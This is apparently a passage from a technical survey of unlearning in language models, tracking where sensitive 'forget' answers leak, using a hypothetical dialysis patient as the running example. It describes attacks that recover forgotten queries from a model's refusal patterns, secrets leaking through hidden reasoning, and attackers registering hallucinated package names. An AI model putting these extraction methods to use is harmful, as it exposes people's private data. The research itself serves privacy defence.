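A different reward could avoid using the stored reply. Scholten and colleagues tried one that favours the sample least like the others. On Llama-3.2-3B it preserved more utility, and the replies they read suggested that the model had forgotten the answers, although they did not measure this with a judge model. The reward could favour the wrong reply late in training. If four replies are refusals and the fifth is "the Harrow kidney clinic", the program would select the fifth because it is least like the others.

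They also restarted PMC after it had settled on mediocre replies, this time measuring distance from the new model's replies instead of the original model's. This can improve forgetting, but it has the same weakness. If the new model mostly refuses, a reply that names the clinic would earn a high reward because it differs from the usual refusal.

PMC also needs sensitive text when the forget set consists of documents. In a small experiment with BBC articles from MUSE, Scholten and colleagues cut each sentence at eight random points, had the model write five continuations from each, and trained on the continuation that differed most. This gave better trade-offs between forgetting and utility than SimNPO, but they think the benchmark has too few questions to support a conclusion. For Mara Ilic, the developer would have to give the model sentences from the hospital letter, and some of the fragments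 would include the clinic's name.

### Unlearning invented software packages

In May 2026, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues published *LLM Ghostbusters*, which adapts PMC to a problem unrelated to privacy. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, and anyone who follows the recommendation then installs that code. The paper's method, adaptive unlearning, is designed to stop models from inventing these names.

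Nobody can list all the invented names in advance, so the method looks for them during training. The model writes code for a set of prompts, and a program checks every package name against PyPI, the public register of Python packages. The loss raises the probability of tokens in real package names, uses NPO to lower the probability of tokens in invented ones, and keeps the surrounding text close to what the model would normally write. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the search continues.

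Spracklen and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-Coder models on 20 prompts and tested them on 40 new variants. The table shows the share of recommended packages that the models invented and the average score on four coding tests.

| Method | Invented packages, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Invented packages, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
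| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| PMC | 11.8% | 51.7 | 16.7% | 67.8 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

PMC did much worse here than on TOFU. It roughly halved the share of invented packages on the smaller model, but it also lowered coding ability by 15 points, and gradient ascent did better on both measures. One possible reason is that PMC trains on a whole reply to change a few words of it, while gradient ascent in this experiment applied only to the invented names.

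The experiments also cast doubt on PMC's practice of drawing new samples in every epoch. The smaller model still invented 13.8% of its packages when it trained only once on each batch of replies, but only 4.0% when it trained 14 times on each batch before drawing new ones. Scholten and colleagues credit constant resampling for PMC's resistance to attacks, but Spracklen and colleagues did not test their models against attacks.

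Adaptive unlearning is an answer-based method because part of its loss applies to the unwanted text, even though the model wrote that text itself. That part had a large effect on the larger model, where suppressing invented names without reinforcing real ones reduced the share to 7.1%, while reinforcing real names without suppressing invented ones left it at 24.1%. On the smaller model, either one alone left it at about 12%.

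The method works only where a program can tell good output from bad. A program can check package names against PyPI, but if an attacker registered an invented name before training, the method would reinforce it. For Mara Ilic's clinic, the program would need a record of where she is treated.

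## What stays exposed when no answers are supplied

Leaving out the forget answers protects Mara Ilic only if the questions are harmless by themselves. A reader learns very little from "Which clinic treats Mara Ilic?", since most people have been to a clinic. But from "When did Mara Ilic begin dialysis?", a reader learns that her kidneys have failed, which is probably more sensitive to her than the missing date.

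### Queries that contain the secret

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) give two similar examples in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. A clinical assistant may have unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment, and a legal assistant may refuse to discuss one company's planned takeover of another. In each case the secret is the link between two things, so a query that names both already reveals it. Deleting the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Does Mara Ilic attend the Harrow kidney clinic?" therefore does not protect the secret.

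A developer could leave such questions out of the forget set, but the model might keep answering them. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SUITE, a benchmark on four real topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and the reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with NPO on direct questions alone, it still revealed 16% of the facts when asked directly and 92% when asked in reverse. With RMU, the figures were 4% and 100%.

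Adding reverse questions to the forget set and using a more varied retain set cut NPO's figure on reverse questions to zero, but RMU's only to 96%. Both methods trained on the answers, so a query-only method might behave differently. If it behaved the same way, the developer would have to add reverse questions such as "Which patient attends the Harrow kidney clinic?" to the forget set, as MAGE does, which would put the clinic's name back in the file.

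### Vaguer queries and bare names

Rewording a query so that it reveals less usually makes it cover more.

| Forget query | What a reader learns | What else the model might stop answering |
|---|---|---|
| "When did Mara Ilic begin dialysis?" | She is on dialysis | Little |
| "What treatment does Mara Ilic receive?" | She receives some treatment | Questions about treatment she discusses openly |
| "What is known about Mara Ilic's health?" | Something about her health is private | Whether she ran last year's marathon |
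| "Mara Ilic" | Something about her is private | Anything about her, including her job |

A vague query can also fail to elicit the sensitive answer. RULE, PURGE and partial model collapse all act on the replies the model samples. If a general question about Mara Ilic's health usually brings up the marathon, training may change that reply but not what the model says about the clinic.

SUITE shows how easily a model loses neighbouring facts, even when the answers in the forget set identify the target exactly. Before unlearning a shuttle disaster, Llama answered 44% of questions about other facts on the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. After training on direct questions about the disaster and retain questions about related topics, it answered 0% to 16%, depending on the method.

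Including retain questions about the shuttle itself reduced this damage. In a harder test, the model had to forget all four topics one after another, and its average score on the closest facts fell from 44% to between 17% and 39%. Peleg and colleagues' proposed method, JensUn++, did best. For Mara Ilic, the developer would need questions about her that the model should still answer, such as where she works. If someone supplies only her name, the developer can't know which questions those are.

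The name can also trigger wrong or garbled answers. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to repeat in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered "L", but after training on the narrower data, every method except JensUn++ produced a wrong answer or gibberish. RMU disrupted replies whenever the word had a capital C, but not when it was in lower case. A chess player also called Mara Ilic could disappear from the model's answers in the same way.

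### Recovering forgotten queries from a model's refusals

Forget queries may leak even if the developer deletes the query file after training. In September 2026, Au and colleagues showed that someone who can only read a model's replies may be able to work out what it refuses to discuss, and from that what the developer made it forget. Their attack identified the forgotten person, or pair of linked entities, in every run of the main experiment. It then reconstructed most of the forgotten questions: 86% on DUSK (a benchmark where forget and retain data overlap), 95% on PISTOL (which tests relations between pairs of entities), and 87% on TOFU. A judge model counted a reconstruction if it covered the same topic as a real forget query, even if the wording differed.

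The methods tested were DPO, NPO and LUNAR. LUNAR shifts the model's activations towards those it has when it says it cannot answer. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks.

| Method | Share of forget queries recovered | Share of reconstructed queries that were right |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% |
| NPO | 94% | 53% |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% |

The attack could recover the questions even when the model hid the answers well. On PISTOL, the NPO model's replies shared no words with the forget answers, yet the attack recovered 96% of the forget queries.

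The attack needs no access to the weights, the original model or the forget set, but it makes several assumptions:

- The attacker has a collection of retained questions, meaning questions that the model should still answer.
- The forgotten person or company also appears in those retained questions.
- The forgotten questions resemble retained questions about other people or companies.
- The attacker can put hundreds or thousands of questions to the model.

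Benchmarks fit these conditions. TOFU asks similar questions about all its authors, and the attack had only 223 candidate names to consider. A public chatbot might know about millions of people, and an outsider is unlikely to have a list of retained questions that includes Mara Ilic. But an employer who already knows her name doesn't have to search for it. The employer could ask about her education, career and health, and notice that the model refuses only the questions about dialysis.

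Au and colleagues did not test any method that teaches refusals from queries alone, so their success rates do not carry over to RULE or plain refusal training. Both methods probably share the underlying weakness, because the attack works by finding refusals and never uses a forget answer. RULE even rewards refusals that name the person. But plain refusal training misses some forget queries and affects some neighbouring ones, which could make the reconstruction less complete and less accurate.

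The outcome is harder to predict for methods that don't aim for refusals. Partial model collapse can lead a model to invent facts, and PURGE can lead it to give wrong answers. An attack that looks for refusals might miss both. But the attack still worked against NPO, whose loss contains no refusal either.

According to Au and colleagues, varying the wording of refusals would probably not stop the attack, and refusing more questions would make the model less useful and might still leave a visible boundary. They would like unlearned models to respond without reliably showing an observer which subjects were forgotten. A rule against discussing any private person's health might come close to this for Mara Ilic, because a refusal would then reveal nothing about her in particular.

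### Judges that need the answer

Someone still has to check that the model no longer names the clinic. Researchers increasingly use a judge model for this, but when the fact is private, the judge must be given the true answer, which word-overlap scores also require.

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), who are not the group behind MAGE, study reasoning models in *CiPO*. These models can disclose a secret in their reasoning even when the final answer does not. CiPO shows the model the forget answer and asks it for a plausible false one, with reasoning that leads to it. It first trains the model to give this false reply. In later rounds, it also makes the model's current reply to each forget query less likely.

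The supplied data already contains the forget answer, and the evaluation sends it to another company. GPT-4o receives the question, the true answer and the model's answer, and judges whether the model is correct. In a separate prompt, it receives the forgotten fact and the model's reasoning, and gives a leak score from 0 to 1. On questions about real public figures, CiPO reduced correct answers from 80% to 32% and the leak score from 0.79 to 0.44. Checking only final answers would have missed most of the leak from a simpler method, which replaced only the final answer with a refusal. That method reduced correct answers to 5%, but its leak score was still 0.64.

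*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) uses a judge model both to build a filter and to test it. The judge labels sentences that leak forgotten facts, and a small detector learns from those labels. When the detector flags a sentence in a reply, the system cuts the reasoning off there and steers the model towards a refusal. On TOFU-style questions, no final answer leaked the facts. But the weights do not change, and in the largest test the detector flagged at least one sentence for each of the 400 forget queries. If the system protected Mara Ilic, the model could still write her clinic's name in its hidden reasoning whenever someone asked.

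SUITE shows how many copies of an answer a thorough test may need. For each fact, it has a direct question, a reverse question and an indirect question that never names the topic, each worded 15 ways. The fact counts as remembered if a judge model finds that even one reply reveals it. For Mara Ilic, a test on this scale would have the clinic's name as the correct answer to 30 questions and include it in the text of 15 more.

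Testing with only direct questions can understate what a model still reveals. After RMU training on direct questions alone, the model revealed 4% of the Challenger facts in reply to direct questions, but 80% when Peleg and colleagues also asked indirect ones. The judge they used, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is an open model, so a developer could run it in-house.

### What a developer can check without the answer

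A developer can count refusals, look for gibberish and test the retained abilities without having the sensitive answers, such as where Mara Ilic goes for treatment. Gibberish matters because it shows users that something is wrong with the model's knowledge of a subject. After Llama had unlearned SUITE's four topics in turn, 84% of its replies to forget queries were gibberish with gradient difference, 25% with NPO and none with JensUn++. In a user study, people's judgments of what counted as gibberish differed from the judge model's in only 4 of 278 cases.

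Another check that needs no answer compares replies about forgotten people with replies about people the model has never heard of. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) replaced TOFU's forgotten authors with newly invented ones in the same questions. They used a program to score each reply for signs of refusal or repetition, then measured how often a reply about a forgotten author looked more abnormal than one about a new author. A result of 0.5 means the scores do not distinguish the two groups. For eleven unlearning methods, the results differed from 0.5 by 0.10 to 0.37.

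Passing this test does not show that the model has forgotten anything. After a short run of gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B still recalled about 98% of the content it was meant to forget about ten authors, but it scored 0.86 out of 1 for protection against this kind of leak. DPO scored lower, at 0.79, although it had suppressed most of the answers. A program without the correct answer has no basis for flagging "the Harrow kidney clinic" as more abnormal than "the Croydon kidney clinic".

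Mara Ilic knows where she is treated, so she could check some of the replies herself. If she says none is right, the developer learns only a few places where she is not treated. If she confirms one, she has disclosed the answer. She also could not read the thousands of replies that a careful test would produce.

### Auditable unlearning

In November 2026, Tiwary and colleagues proposed that a developer should be able to show that a deletion request changed the model. They call this auditability. The audit compares the original model with the unlearned one. With p₀ as the answer's probability before unlearning, p as its probability afterwards and |a| as its number of tokens, the main measure is

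G = log(p₀/p) / |a|

If the probability of "the Harrow kidney clinic" fell from 0.46 to one in a million, the gap G would be about 3.3. G should be close to zero for a retained fact. Auditability is the chance that a randomly chosen forget answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained answer, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

This audit still has the evaluation problem, because it calculates the gap on the forget answer. It also measures change rather than removal. If refusal training made only the first word of the clinic's name less likely, as in the earlier example, G would be about 0.95, which might be enough to pass the audit even though the model could still complete the name.

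Tiwary and colleagues argue that methods that do not act on the probability of forget answers leave nothing to audit. This could be a problem for some query-only methods, but the paper's experiments do not settle whether it is. Gradient ascent, which does act on that probability, was among the methods that failed the audit. It failed on ten authors after forgetting almost nothing, and on twenty after damaging both retained and forgotten facts.

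GapWiden trains the unlearned model until the average gap on the forget answers reaches a chosen margin, while keeping the gap on retained answers near zero. It therefore needs the forget answers. It also trains on the same kind of measure that the audit uses, so a good audit result afterwards is not independent evidence of deletion.

The chosen margin is 6, which is large for a short answer. For the four-token answer naming Mara Ilic's clinic, the probability falls by a factor of e²⁴, from 0.46 to about two in a hundred billion. The answer is then tens of thousands of times less likely than in a model that never read the hospital letter, so the training could create a strong suppression trace. In the experiments, GapWiden made forgotten authors easier to detect from the model's replies.

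GapVeil is meant to hide that trace from users. When someone asks a question, the original model drafts a reply, and the system uses both models to calculate the gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and asks for another, blocking the content words from the rejected one. If three new drafts also fail, it returns the draft with the smallest gap, which could still contain the answer.

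The original model therefore keeps writing the replies. When asked about Mara Ilic, it would name the clinic in nearly half of its first drafts for as long as the service ran. Tiwary and colleagues warn that using this approach with downloadable models would carry severe privacy risks, because someone with the weights might exploit the gap to extract the deleted data.

On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, the two stages raised the average score on retained facts from 0.63 to 0.96 for the largest model. On MUSE's news articles, that score fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the filter often rejected correct replies about similar subjects. The leak protection scores also overstate protection, because a method gets a perfect score whenever replies about forgotten authors look less abnormal than those about new ones, even though an attacker could reverse the test. After GapVeil, the remaining leakage,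 measured as distance from 0.5, was between 0.11 and 0.15. This was a large improvement for gradient difference, which started at 0.37, but not for gradient ascent, which started at 0.10.

### Where the forget answer appears

The table assumes that the queries do not contain the answer. "Samples" means text that the model generates during unlearning or, for REDaCT and GapVeil, while people use it. The last column shows how researchers used the true answers to test each method.

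| Method | Supplied data | Model's own samples | Reward | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO | Yes | Not used | None | Word overlap, probability |
| DPO with refusals | Yes, as the worse reply | Not used | None | Word overlap, probability |
| RMU | Yes, if the passage contains it | Not used | None | Multiple-choice questions |
| Refusals only | No | Not used | None | Word overlap, probability |
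| MAGE, then NPO | No, only a name | Yes, usually inside a question | None | Word overlap |
| RULE | No, unless passages serve as queries | Yes, when the model gives it | No | Word overlap |
| PURGE | No | Yes, when the model gives it | Yes, in the list of forbidden items | Word overlap |
| Partial model collapse | No | Yes, mostly early in training | Yes, in the original model's reply | Word overlap |
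| CiPO | Yes | Yes, in the replies it trains against | None | Judge model, word overlap |
| JensUn++ | Yes, as openings that the model learns to break off | Not used | None | Judge model |
| REDaCT | Yes | Yes, including after release | None | Judge model |
| GapWiden and GapVeil | Yes | Yes, in drafts after release | None | Matching words, probability gap |
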